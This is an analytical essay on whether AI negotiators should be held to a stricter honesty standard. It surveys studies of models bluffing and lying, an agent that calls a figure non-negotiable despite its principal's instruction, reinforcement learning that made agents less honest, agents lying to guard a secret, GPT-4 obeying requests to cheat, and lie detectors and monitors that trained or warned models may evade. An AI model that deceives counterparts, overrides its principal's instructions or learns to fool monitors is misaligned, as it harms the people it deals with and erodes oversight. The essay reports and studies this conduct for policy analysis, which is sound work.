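Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied more often than any other model and ranked twelfth of the thirteen for bargaining skill. GPT-5 earned the most with a middling lie rate, so a model can bargain very well without being among the biggest liars. These results don't show that lying reduces earnings, because the models differ in many ways besides honesty.

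The two studies' findings are compatible. The comparison of models in *Used Car Salesbots?* could not have detected an advantage even if one existed. The paper also scored every kind of misleading talk, while *PieArena* counted specific false claims. Haggling over rice involves little besides price, but when salary, start date and location are all negotiable, a lie about which terms matter can win concessions.

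A larger set of games, with newer models, suggests that lying brings a small advantage at most. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations to test whether an AI negotiator behaves differently when its principal is present. They used eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, and seven games, ranging from the sale of a bicycle to the division of books, hats and balls that the Facebook agents had played. In half of the runs, each agent had its principal's preferences in writing. In the other half, one agent had to learn them from a principal, played by another model, who also had to approve the final deal.

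The agents with a principal present earned 13.7 per cent more on average and treated their counterparts worse. GPT-5.6 Sol checked whether agents made inaccurate statements about the state of the talks, invented urgency (such as threatening to turn to other buyers when there were none) or made promises outside the scope of the game. The share that did at least one of these rose from 2.6 to 5.5 per cent with a principal present. These figures exclude most ordinary bluffing, so they cannot be compared with the lie rates in *PieArena*.

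Preference hardening, as Pan and colleagues call it, is when an agent presents a wish as a fixed limit, and it is the closest thing to a bluff in the study. It rose from 2.9 to 17.4 per cent of runs. In one of these runs, the principal described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and asked the agent not to invent a stricter limit. The agent still told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable, so a principal evidently cannot rely on instructions alone to get an honest negotiator.

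This bluffing did little for the agents' earnings. Preference hardening had a correlation of only 0.08 with payout, and the other misbehaviour had almost none. Payout was more strongly correlated with a high opening offer (0.39) and smaller concessions (0.18). When the principal answered every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", the agents still misbehaved more than agents without a principal, but they no longer earned more. The extra earnings seem to have come from what the principal told the agent.

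A low correlation is weaker evidence of a small effect when the behaviour is rare. If inventing a rival buyer raised the payout by a third of a standard deviation but happened in only one game in a hundred, the correlation would be about 0.03. The study therefore doesn't rule out that false threats work well when agents make them. It is better evidence about preference hardening, which was common enough for a large effect to show.

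### Training a model to make money

None of the models so far was trained specifically to bargain. A firm that wants a good AI negotiator might well train one, most obviously by rewarding it for the money it makes. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. The score was the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if the talks failed, with no separate reward for lying.

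The researchers trained buyers and sellers separately, using two versions of the method, GRPO and CISPO, and matched each against an untrained copy of the model. The table shows the changes under the training condition, where the trained agent knew both limits. A change of 0.10 in price or earnings is a tenth of the surplus, and honesty is scored on the 0-to-4 scale.

| Trained agent | Price in completed deals | Its own earnings | Its honesty score |
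|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | −0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | −0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | +0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | +0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 |

After training, all four agents made more money and became less honest. The extra money came from their untrained counterparts. Before the seller was trained with CISPO, buyers facing it got 63 per cent of the surplus. Afterwards they lost money on average, because they agreed to prices above their own maximum. A person would be unlikely to do that for a bag of rice she could buy for less elsewhere, so the size of the agents' gains partly reflects a gullible opponent.

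More dishonesty did not always bring higher earnings. When neither side knew the other's limit, as in most real bargaining, the trained sellers' honesty fell even further, by 0.74 and 0.85, and their earnings fell by 0.10 and 0.28 of the surplus. They got higher prices in the deals they completed, so the loss must have come from negotiations that ended without a deal.

Training one model to play both sides did not produce a fair balance either. When only the buyer knew both sides' limits, the share of the available surplus that the two sides captured together fell from 90 per cent to 83 per cent after training with CISPO. The prisoner's dilemma shows the same pattern.

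It is less clear how much more the trained agents lied. Miceli-Barone and colleagues print one sale of salt in which the buyer can pay at most $6.17. In the first round, the trained seller says it wants a fair price that benefits both parties and asks for $7.00. They settle at $6.50 in the second round. The judge scored the seller 0 for the whole game, the mark for an outright lie about its minimum, although the seller's opening message makes no claim about a minimum. An untrained seller in the same sale used almost the same bland words and scored 2. The judge may have treated a greedy offer as a lie.

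Miceli-Barone and colleagues say that the harm came through the offers, not the language. The stricter standard does not forbid a high price, so some of the behavior that the training produced would still have been legal. The fall in honesty also depended on details of the method. When the researchers dropped a step that converted scores into ranks, the CISPO buyer's honesty fell half as much, and the GRPO buyer's fell only slightly less than before.

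Even so, the experiment weakens the idea that it is enough to ban firms from telling their systems to lie. Every agent trained in a single role became less honest, by the judge's measure, without being told to. A firm whose system lied could truthfully say that it had only told the system to get good prices.

### How much an honest principal would lose

A principal who objects that honesty will cost her money can use these results to estimate roughly how much. Suppose her system never lies and its counterpart tells 40 lies per 100 messages, as Gemini 3 Pro did. If the link in *PieArena* were entirely causal, she would get about 1.3 points less of the surplus than if both systems had lied equally often. She would sell the laptop for about 148.70 instead of 150. Against a counterpart that lied in every message, she would get about 146.80. In the prisoner's dilemma example, her price was 135.

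The same percentage is worth more money when the surplus is larger. Zhu and colleagues also used a property sale with a surplus of $200,000, where 1.3 points would be about $2,600 and a full unit about $6,500. If the tenant would settle her $10,000 claim for $3,000 and the landlord is prepared to pay all of it, the surplus is $7,000. She would lose roughly $90 at Gemini 3 Pro's rate and $225 at a full unit.

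These calculations apply a figure from deals with several terms to deals over price, where lies may be worth more because there is less else to discuss. They also rely on games in which lying has few consequences. The grocery traders have no memory of earlier negotiations, so a liar never meets a counterpart that has learned to distrust it. No one loses real money, and no one walks away offended, as a person might. The games are therefore a better guide to a single sale to a stranger than to dealings with regular customers.

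The quality of the model matters much more than its honesty. In the negotiation with the contractor, GPT-5 took 21 points more of the surplus than Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied more. A principal who can afford only a weak system is put at a greater disadvantage by that system than by a ban on bluffing. The ban would not close the gap between rich and poor principals, but it would cause little of it.

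Someone who uses an AI to bargain with a human may start with an advantage. Zhu and colleagues had business-school students, most of them at the end of a negotiation course, bargain against GPT-5. In 68 sessions of the property sale, where the students were selling, GPT-5 took 60 per cent of the surplus and the students 40. In a job negotiation with several terms, after extra coaching, the students got 54 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. If a ban on lying reduced GPT-5's share of the property sale by three points, it would still be well ahead. The lie rates come from games between models, so they don't show how much of GPT-5's lead over the students came from bluffing. A ban could reduce its share by more than three points if people believe a model's bluffs more readily than other models do.

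When two sides bargain only over price, the other side gains whatever the honest side loses. A loss of a few points is harder on someone selling her own car than on a retailer, which can spread it over all its sales.

### Whether silence makes up the difference

Under the stricter standard, a negotiator may still refuse to discuss its limit, which in theory recovers most of what it loses by not bluffing. None of the simulations compares this silence with bluffing in otherwise identical talks, though one compares it with telling the truth about the limit.

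Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, built a set of 1,764 consumer negotiations, such as disputes over refunds and medical bills. The counterpart follows a fixed script of low offers, false "final" offers, invented deadlines and claims that company policy prevents a better offer. Liu wrote a simple program to bargain against it. The program doesn't reveal its principal's limit, shares useful evidence such as a receipt, and asks for a supervisor when told that an offer is final. On a scale where 0 is a deal at the principal's limit and 1 is the best result a faithful agent could reach, the program averaged 0.70. When Liu added one sentence to its messages stating the limit, the average fell to 0.00.

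Liu's script makes that second result certain, because a counterpart that learns the limit offers exactly that amount and stays there. He says today's language models behave less harshly, and the grocery games support this. Agents that exposed their own limit without knowing their counterpart's got more than half the surplus with every model. When both sides knew both limits, they split the surplus almost evenly. An agent that discloses its limit can thus lose anything from none to all of the surplus, depending on how well the counterpart exploits it. Counterparts will presumably get better at this, so it is safer not to disclose the limit.

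The first result is more encouraging for an honest negotiator. Liu's program did well against a counterpart that bluffed, and its strategy doesn't depend on false statements. It ignored the pressure, produced evidence and appealed to someone above the counterpart. It helped that Liu wrote the program knowing how the scenarios worked, and the scripted counterpart would not have responded to a bluff about a rival offer anyway. But any honest agent could use these tactics. They also fit Pan and colleagues' finding that firm offers are more closely associated with higher earnings than claims about being unable to move are.

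Language models have difficulty keeping secrets. Liu tested 17 open models in the same negotiations, and they revealed their principal's limit in 2 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the model. He tried different instructions and a software guard on one model, but neither raised the overall success rate by much. A principal whose system can neither bluff nor keep a secret would be worse off than the estimates above suggest.

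Staying silent is even harder when someone presses for an explanation. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates an office where AI agents divide up work for four employees. Two of them, Alice and Carol, have told friends in confidence that they want to avoid Bob, who has harassed them, but one of the two has to work with him. Their agents can read these messages, are told not to reveal private matters, and must answer another agent that keeps asking for "the actual obstacle". No money is involved, but the agents are in the position of a seller who is asked "why can't you go lower?" and would rather not say.

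An agent in this position can stay honest and keep the secret by declining to give a reason, but few did. Of 140 agents running on seven open models, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob. Among these, 41 made false claims, usually that their employee was well suited to the other task, when she had privately said she was unprepared for it. Another 66 made no specific false claim but presented a true consideration as if it were the real reason. The remaining 28 did neither. A model judge sorted the agents, and people reviewed the ones it labelled deceptive.

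Fewer agents made false claims when they ran on the two closed models, 4 of 20 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 2 of 20 with GPT-5.6 Sol. But in a separate test, GPT-5.6 Sol often misled by saying something true. Alice's agent could accept a meeting that clashed with Bob's and then cite it as the reason for staying away from him, and GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 8 of 10 runs. When Alice had no wish to avoid Bob, agents usually asked to move the meeting. The stricter standard would allow the excuse, since the meeting was real.

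Only 16 of 70 runs ended with a valid division of tasks, because in most runs neither agent gave way. Because Taraz and colleagues designed the conflict so that one side had to lose, the deadlocks are not evidence that refusing to explain fails in a sale where both sides can gain.

The effect of changing the agents' instructions is more useful for a rule on bluffing. Without any instruction about confidentiality, 71 per cent of the agents revealed the wish to avoid Bob, compared with 1 per cent of those strongly instructed to protect private information. But the share that neither lied nor misled also fell, from 38 to 21 per cent. Telling the agents to keep a secret made many of them lie or mislead to hide it. An AI negotiator told to guard its principal's minimum price may do the same, and the principal may never find out.

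Taraz and colleagues then compared 100 agents told never to lie on Alice's behalf with 100 agents not given that instruction. Of the instructed agents, 30 made false claims and 34 misled with true statements, compared with 28 and 38 of the others. The instruction did change the written reasoning that the models produce before they answer. In the main experiment, about half of the agents that made a false claim had first noted in this reasoning that it was false, and most of those then justified making it anyway. With the instruction, 16 of the false claims came with no such note, compared with 9 without it. Taraz and colleagues suspect that the instruction led agents to lie without first raising the doubt. The numbers are small and come from five models in one scenario, but they suggest that a firm could not meet the stricter standard just by adding a sentence to the prompt.

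## Whether a machine's lies can be caught

Telling the agents in *Trilemma* never to lie did not reduce their lying, so a rule against bluffing would need someone to catch the systems that break it. The difficulty of catching them is also one of the arguments for the rule. A buyer can protect herself by being suspicious only if she has some idea which statements to suspect. If a machine's lies look exactly like its true statements, she must either believe them all and sometimes overpay, or discount them all and sometimes walk away from an honest seller. On this argument, the rule has to bind the speaker because the buyer's suspicion can't protect her.

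The difficulty of catching a machine's lies supports a stricter standard for machines only if their lies are harder to catch than human ones. People's bluffs may also be hard to spot, yet the ordinary standard allows them. If being hard to catch were enough to rule out a bluff, people couldn't bluff either.

### What a listener can tell

People are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truth. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgements*, pooled 206 reports in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, without training or aids. On average the judges were right 54 per cent of the time, recognising 61 per cent of true statements and just under 48 per cent of lies.

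Losing the speaker's face and voice seems to make little difference to how well people detect lies. Judges who read a transcript did about as well as those who heard the speaker or watched a video with sound. Those who watched silent video did worse, at about 50.5 per cent accuracy. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people imagine a liar as visibly tormented, and an honest person who is afraid of being disbelieved can look tormented too. A buyer who deals with a chatbot therefore loses cues that would have helped her very little.

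These studies are an imperfect guide to bargaining. The typical message lasted 52 seconds, few judges had any special incentive to be right, and none could look anything up. A buyer can compare prices, ask for a repair record, or discover a month later that the battery is bad. Such evidence exposes many lies about the goods, whether a person or a machine tells them, but rarely a bluff, because a buyer who paid 150 may never learn that the seller would have taken 100.

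The closest experiment in which people judged a machine's lies is an interrogation game, *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026). Visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two chatbots about a fictional incident, such as an offensive email sent from a festival's account. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but one had to tell the truth and the other was allowed to lie. Players could ask each chatbot up to four questions before deciding which one to shut off.

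Players chose correctly in 235 of 415 games, or 56.6 per cent. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be from about 52 to 61 per cent. Players who used all eight questions did no better than average. Those who accused a chatbot outright were right 50.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for the rest, perhaps because the accusers had already made up their minds. A buyer would probably find the task harder, because she faces only one seller and has no truthful counterpart to compare it with.

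The lies left traces in the text. The lying chatbot answered with a question three times as often as the truthful one, and it hedged in 30 per cent of its answers, compared with 17 per cent for the truthful one. A simple statistical classifier that used such features identified the liar in 75.6 per cent of games. A buyer's own software could look for the same habits. But Candussio and colleagues built the classifier from games in which they knew who was lying, and a developer who learned which habits revealed a system's lies could train the system to avoid them.

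Some evidence suggests that machines' lies are already harder to detect than people's. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) compares transcripts of Mafia, a party game in which a few players must conceal that they are killing off the others. The guilty players were consistently harder to identify when language models played than when people did. However, this finding rests on 35 games between models, in a setting where everyone expects to hear lies.

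A buyer might ask an AI system to judge the seller's statements, but models can err badly by trusting too much or too little. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes earlier work in which chatbots accepted nearly all of people's statements as true, even when prompted to be suspicious. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also found that models acting as buyers were rather credulous. By contrast, *Should I Trust You?* (2025) reports that a model labelled 41.3 per cent of negotiation messages from a strategy game as deceptive. Data from other games put the rate of lying among human players at about 5 per cent. If that rate held here, no more than about one in eight of the model's accusations could have been right. A method built for the task did better, but the researchers could check its verdicts only against the orders players later gave in the game.

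*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some models, most often OpenAI's o4-mini, invented alternatives to the deal they were negotiating. A listener can't refute a claim like "another buyer has offered me 160" by reasoning about it, because it is plausible and the seller, not the listener, knows whether it is true.

### What an inspector can tell

Someone with access to the system's instructions and logs is much better placed to catch its lies. If the seller told the system that she would accept 100, and the log shows that it told a buyer the minimum was 170, the statement was false. The inspector doesn't need to interpret the system's tone or guess its motives. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) call it trivial for a monitor with full information to detect lies that a model was prompted to tell. If the system instead learned to bluff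 in training, its prompt won't contain an instruction to bluff, but it will usually contain the limit that the system misstates.

An inspector can directly check an AI negotiator's claim about its limit only against its private instructions, so the inspector must be able to obtain those instructions and trust them. A seller could evade the rule by giving her system a false minimum and keeping the real figure in her head. This would be awkward for a company that sells thousands of items, because its software needs the true limits to close deals. But a person selling one laptop could approve a lower offer herself when it came.

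The inspector also needs a narrow question with a fairly clear answer, such as whether the system stated a minimum above the one in its instructions. Whether the system was dishonest is too broad a question, and the model judges' ratings of dishonesty in the simulated negotiations often conflicted.

An automated monitor can help catch lies during a negotiation. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) had one language model sell another a used car for $12,600. The seller had information that the transmission was failing and would need a repair costing about $6,000, but its instructions were not to reveal this. A small third model read the seller's private reasoning and messages and warned the buyer whenever it judged that the seller was hiding something.

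Buyers walked away more often when the monitor was in place. Weaker buyers still accepted bad deals after a warning, because they could not turn it into a sensible counteroffer. When the seller's prompt mentioned the monitor, the seller behaved differently but still concealed the fault. Coffey and colleagues checked 60 of the warnings for false alarms, but this check does not show how many deceptions the monitor missed. The concealed fault was also material, so the experiment concerns conduct that the ordinary standard already restricts.

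If a monitor flags a seller's claim, "170 is my lowest price", as false during the negotiation, the buyer learns that the seller would take less, and the seller ends up worse off than if he hadn't bluffed. A marketplace that ran such a monitor would in practice ban bluffing, even if its written rules allowed it.

### Lie detectors for language models

Researchers have also tried to detect lies without knowing the facts. One method uses a probe, a small program that learns to tell true statements from lies by reading the numerical activity inside a model as it produces them. Other researchers ask the model follow-up questions or have a second model read its written reasoning.

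Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on AI models for the UK government's AI Security Institute. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of true statements it clears. Guessing scores 0.5. When a prompt induced a model to lie, the detectors typically scored between 0.81 and 0.85. The researchers then trained 13 models to behave in some hidden way and deny it. Some of these models, for example, adjusted their answers to the user's gender and denied knowing it when asked. On the 13 models, the three detectors that did not read the models' written reasoning fell to between 0.50 and 0.65.

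The detector that read the reasoning stayed at 0.82. That score overstates its ability, because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning openly mentioned the hidden behaviour. For bargaining, the drop on trained lies is more worrying, since a system rewarded for good prices may learn to bluff without being prompted to.

Detectors are also worse at catching lies unlike those they were trained on. Hopkins and colleagues collected lies of several types, including false statements of fact and pretended incompetence, and trained models to recognise half of the types. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random true statement. The score was 0.95 on familiar types and between 0.70 and 0.75 on new ones. The labels used as the correct answers were also doubtful, since about a quarter of them changed when a second model reviewed them with fuller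 information.

A newer study, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging. The researchers trained more elaborate probes on 163,016 conversations, which they believe is the largest collection of its kind. In one test, two models gave the same denial of having a certain hidden goal, which was true for one model and a lie for the other. The wording couldn't reveal which model was lying, just as the words "170 is my lowest price" don't reveal whether a seller means them. The probe caught 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials. Cooney and his colleagues had found probes ineffective in the same setting, so the earlier failure was at least partly due to the method.

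Those error rates come from detecting hidden goals, not lies in negotiation, but they illustrate the errors an inspector might face. Suppose a detector with the same rates scanned 10,000 statements, of which 500 were lies. It would catch 470 lies and wrongly flag 285 true statements. If only 100 were lies, it would catch 94 and wrongly flag 297 true statements, so about three in four flags would be wrong. An inspector could use the detector to decide which logs to read, but should not fine anyone on its results alone.

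Some limits would remain even if detectors became perfect. Hollinsworth and colleagues look for statements that a model believes to be false, and leave aside true statements that mislead. Their probes would also miss a false minimum that a system sincerely repeats from its principal, although the stricter standard covers that case.

Detectors that read only the conversation face a more basic obstacle, since they may lack the facts needed to check a claim. EleutherAI, a research group, entered a 19-team lie-detection contest in July 2026. Its method had a small model answer each question itself, list the factual claims in the suspect model's reply, and then judge whether the reply was honest. On the same scale that Hopkins and his colleagues used, the method scored 0.926 without access to the suspect model's internals and 0.945 with it. But the small model has to know the subject, so the method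 can't help with a seller's private limit. EleutherAI also notes that contests of this kind hardly test omission and slanted reporting.

The better methods require access that the buyer normally doesn't have. She sees only the messages. The seller's instructions, the log of its other negotiations and the activity inside its model belong to the seller or the company that supplies the system.

### Catching a liar by numbers

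A system that lies very often gives people many chances to catch it. Suppose each lie has one chance in a thousand of coming to light. The probability that at least one of n lies does so is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

If each lie independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of being caught, a salesman who tells 200 lies a year has about an 18 per cent chance of being caught at least once. An AI negotiator that tells 10,000 has a chance above 99.99 per cent. Operating at a larger scale makes a machine's lies more harmful, but it would also make the machine easier to expose.

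This calculation assumes that each lie has a separate chance of exposure, that victims report what they find to someone who collects the reports, and that this person can trace the lies to one system. The table shows how the yearly chance of exposure changes when only one of these assumptions fails.

| Assumption | Salesman, 200 lies | AI negotiator, 10,000 lies |
|---|---|---|
| All three hold | 18% | over 99.99% |
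| Only one exposed lie in 20 gets reported | 1% | 39% |
| The system works under 500 shop names that nobody connects | 18% | 2% for each shop |
| Nine liars in ten tell only lies that nobody can expose; the tenth has a 1-in-100 chance of exposure for each lie | 9% | 10% |

The last row weakens the argument most. The average chance of exposure is still one in a thousand, but the machine's volume now makes it barely more likely to be caught, because repeating an uncheckable lie 10,000 times does not make it checkable. Bluffs about limits are often uncheckable. Any sale may expose a false claim about a battery, but a lie about the seller's minimum price may never be exposed if she keeps her instructions private and the buyer pays.

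Even when the assumptions hold, catching the system once leaves most of its counterparts unprotected. If it tells 10,000 lies and one in a thousand is exposed, about 9,990 buyers never find out. A fine for the ten known lies would hardly deter the firm, because penalties have to be large when detection is rare. Exposing a lie is far more useful if it entitles an inspector to open the logs, where the other lies can be found.

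A regulator can also compare the lowest prices a system claims with the prices it accepts. A system that calls 170 its lowest price and then sells for 150 may have had a good reason to change its position once. If it does this in thousands of deals, the claims were probably false when it made them. This comparison would miss the bluffs that worked, since a sale at 170 leaves no evidence that the system would have accepted 150.

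Test buyers could fill part of that gap. Evans and colleagues suggest organisations that try to get deployed systems to state falsehoods and then publish the results, much as consumer bodies test products. Suppose testers hear "170 is my lowest price" in 100 negotiations, refuse to go above 150, and get the laptop in 60 of them. Then at least 60 of the claims were false, unless the seller's limit changed after the claim was made. This works well on a retailer with many identical laptops, but not on a person selling just one. A capable system might also learn to recognise testers.

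### Whether machines are cheap to check

Evans and colleagues claim that checking compliance with a high standard could cost much less for machines than for people. An inspector can examine a system before anyone uses it, which has no equivalent for a salesman. A firm can record everything the system says and the context, so that an adjudicator can review any disputed statement. Recording a person so thoroughly would mean constant surveillance, which they think society would probably reject. They add that software could do much of the reviewing, which would reduce the cost and keep more of the record private.

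They also point out that a rule about truth can be simpler to apply than existing law, which often requires proof that a lie caused harm. If a seller misstates its minimum price, an inspector can show that the statement was false by comparing it with the real minimum. Showing that the lie cost the buyer money would also require working out what she would otherwise have paid.

This part of the claim is convincing for a large company. Its AI negotiator works in text and keeps records at little cost, and its negotiating limits are written down. Many firms already record sales calls and set minimum prices for their staff, which narrows the contrast with people. But a salesman can phone a customer from his car without being recorded, and the firm can't replay his conversation a hundred times with small changes to see when he starts to lie.

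The claim that a machine's lies can be caught is much weaker when no independent party holds the record. A person can run an openly available model on her own computer, tell it to bluff, and then delete the log. A dishonest firm could edit its logs or replace a certified system, and preventing either costs money. Catching lies is therefore cheap only if a marketplace or model supplier keeps the records itself and has no stake in the seller's price.

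Developers can also reduce how often models lie. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to make a range of dishonest models honest. Prompts encouraging honesty and further training on general examples against deception worked best. Given what happened in *Trilemma*, prompts alone look like weak protection in a negotiation. Using a lie detector during training is also risky because a model may learn to fool it, as *Avoiding AI Deception* warns. An inspector should therefore keep at least one test that developers have not used in training.

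The case for a stricter standard is strongest if nobody can catch a machine's bluffs, but then only scrupulous firms will obey it, and their principals will be at a disadvantage against negotiators that still bluff. If inspectors can catch the bluffs, the standard is enforceable, but its supporters can no longer argue that machine lies are undetectable.

The two halves of the argument are consistent only because different people are trying to detect the lies. The buyer cannot tell during the talks whether 170 is really the seller's minimum, but an inspector with the AI's log and instructions often can afterwards. Under the ordinary standard, an inspector would find thousands of bluffs but could do nothing about them, because the standard permits them.

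But this supports a different rule for machines mainly because machines are easier to inspect. People detect lies face to face barely better than chance, so a buyer who can't tell when a chatbot is lying is not much worse off than she would be with a salesman. The Mafia result suggests she may be somewhat worse off, but measuring the difference would require experiments in which people bargain with machines.

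Instead of banning bluffs, a regulator could also use inspection to publish how often each system's claims about its lowest price are false. A buyer who knew that a system's "lowest price" was false 60 per cent of the time would treat it as an asking price, though a seller who really could go no lower would still struggle to be believed.

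## What people want from AI negotiators and how they treat them

If a regulator published how often each system bluffs, buyers might avoid the systems that bluff most, but some sellers would choose them for that reason. Whether a stricter honesty standard could last depends partly on what people ask of the systems that negotiate for them. The way counterparts treat a machine would also affect how much the standard disadvantages those people.

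### What principals ask for

The closest study of principals predates current language models. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) asked American online workers how willing they would be to authorise each of 17 bargaining tactics, from 1 (never) to 7 (certainly). Three were misrepresentations, such as exaggerating one's alternatives to a deal. Three withheld information, such as one's real bottom line, and four used negative emotions, such as anger. The researchers combined these ten ratings into a score for deception.

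In the first study, 741 people imagined negotiating over something important, such as a car or a house. Those who expected to program an agent to negotiate for them endorsed deception more, averaging 4.17, compared with 3.86 for those who expected to negotiate in person. Among those who expected to negotiate in person, experienced negotiators endorsed more deception than novices did. Among those who expected to use an agent, experience made no significant difference. Novices seem willing to let an agent use deception they would hesitate to use themselves. A second study of 173 people found a gap between agent and in-person negotiation in the same direction, but it could have arisen by chance.

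The deception score covers much more than the stricter standard forbids. Withholding information averaged between 5.1 and 5.2 across the three studies, while misrepresentation averaged between 3.5 and 3.8, slightly below the midpoint of the scale. So people clearly wanted an agent that would keep their limit secret, which the stricter standard allows, but were lukewarm about one that would lie about it. This somewhat weakens the objection that principals would lose a service they value, although with an average near the midpoint, many people may still be willing to authorise a lie.

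In the third study, 190 people chose their agent's tactics and then spent ten minutes dividing 20 items with an agent that supposedly represented another participant. Some faced a tough agent that opened by demanding nearly everything and gave ground slowly, while others faced a fair one. None of these agents lied or withheld information. When participants rated the tactics again afterward, the average deception score had risen from 4.10 to 4.32 among those who faced a tough opponent and fallen from 4.30 to 3.99 among those who faced a fair one. The two changes differed significantly, but only the fall was significant on its own. Mell and colleagues stress that tough opponents make people more willing to deceive, but their figures better support the finding that fair opponents make people less willing.

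Either way, the result complicates the advice to replace bluffs with firm offers. The tough agents made high demands and small concessions, and the stricter standard permits both. A system that bargains hard without lying may still make its counterparts more willing to lie to the next system.

Mell and colleagues conclude that people care about their agent's methods as well as its results, and warn that designers who ignore this could put users off such agents altogether. The warning applies both to a system that refuses to bluff for a user who wants it to and to one that bluffs for a user who would be ashamed of it. If every AI negotiator had to meet the stricter standard, users who wanted their agent to bluff could not switch to one that would. They could still go back to bargaining in person, but it is unknown how many would.

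### Why handing over a task makes it easier to ask for a lie

People who rate imagined tactics have no money at stake. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to what they or their agents reported. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each reported point, so reporting a six every time earned the maximum of 60 cents. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report for them, which they instructed in one of three ways. The table shows the results of the first study, which had 597 participants, beside a rough equivalent for someone selling a laptop.

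| How the participant reported | Share who stayed honest | A laptop seller's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 95% | Talks to the buyer herself |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% | "Tell buyers my minimum is 170" |
| Chose example data for the program to learn from | about 50% | "Sell the way these sellers did" |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% | "Get the best price you can" |

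In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the half who did behaved almost identically. Köbis and colleagues think that people avoid cheating partly because they dislike seeing themselves as cheats. It is harder to avoid seeing yourself that way when you write "if the die shows 1, report 6" than when you turn a dial towards profit and leave the details to the machine.

This explanation fits fairly well with older experiments by de Melo and others, discussed by Mell and colleagues, in which people who programmed an agent treated others more fairly than they did in person. Those participants had to specify a response to every possible offer, and Mell and colleagues suspect that doing so kept them thinking about fairness. In the dice task, though, even people who wrote out every rule were less honest than those who reported for themselves.

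The bottom row of the table needs some caution. Any setting short of full accuracy counted as dishonest, and turning the dial towards profit could only mean false reports, because nothing else would raise the pay. In a negotiation, a seller who asks for the best price may only want patience and a high opening offer. But a system can also carry out her instruction by lying, and she never has to think about whether it will. Most people would probably give an AI negotiator a similar instruction.

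Köbis and colleagues also had 390 people write plain-language instructions for both a language model and a human agent. About a quarter asked for some cheating, with no clear sign that they asked for more from machines than from humans. In another experiment, people earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income, slightly less than the 85.0 per cent they wanted human agents to declare.

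The agents themselves differed far more. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of research it led, compares how often agents obeyed requests to cheat as much as possible. Human agents did so 42 per cent of the time in the dice task and 26 per cent in the tax task, even though obedience earned them a bonus. The language model GPT-4 did so 93 and 61 per cent of the time.

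Suppose 1,000 people delegate the dice task and 150 of them ask for full cheating, which is about the proportion in the experiment. Human agents would carry out 63 of those requests and GPT-4 would carry out 140. The people delegating are no more dishonest when they use GPT-4, but their agent is less likely to refuse.

This is a reason for a stricter standard whether or not machines have motives. The principal has the motive to deceive, delegation makes it more comfortable to act on, and there is no longer a human agent who might refuse. An AI system built to refuse would restore that check.

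The experiment supports a ban on bluffing less directly than a ban on other lies. Misreporting a die roll or an income means lying about a plain fact to someone entitled to the truth. That is closer to lying about a laptop's battery, which the ordinary standard already forbids, than to lying about a minimum price. People also feel less discomfort about exaggerating a minimum price than about inventing a rival bidder, so delegating the exaggeration relieves less discomfort.

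The compliance figures also come from older models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3), and later ones may behave differently. GPT-4, the oldest of the four, mostly stopped cheating on the dice after any reminder about honesty, while the three newer models mostly kept cheating unless the principal's own message ended with an explicit prohibition.

Köbis and colleagues suggest remedies that fall short of a new honesty rule. One is to ensure that people can always choose not to delegate, since 74 per cent of participants in the plain-language studies said they would rather do the task themselves in future. Another is to avoid controls that let a principal claim ignorance of what the machine will do. A negotiating service could ask each seller to tick "yes" or "no" to the question "May the system tell buyers a false minimum price?", so that sellers could not claim ignorance. Judging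 by the die-roll experiments, this would reduce the number of lies but not end them, because about a quarter of people cheated even when they had to tell the machine explicitly to do so.

### Whether people judge a machine's lies more harshly

*Should My Agent Lie for Me?* (Sarkadi, Mei and Awad, 2023) compared how people judge deception by AI systems and by humans. It was another survey from before the current generation of models, with 424 American participants recruited online. Each participant read five stories about deception at work, by a secretary, a marketing expert, a lawyer acting for a client, a drug company's spokesperson and a government's spokesperson. The deceiver was a person for roughly half the participants and an AI system for the rest. The stories also varied in who gained and who suffered. In some the deceiver helped the participant, in some it deceived the participant,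 and in the rest both sides were strangers.

Participants rated from 0 to 10 how permissible the behaviour was, how far they would trust the deceiver, and how willing they would be to use its services. They rated human and AI deceivers almost the same on all three. The estimated difference in permissibility was 0.02 points, and the true difference was probably no larger than about 0.4 in either direction. Whether the participant gained or lost also made no significant difference.

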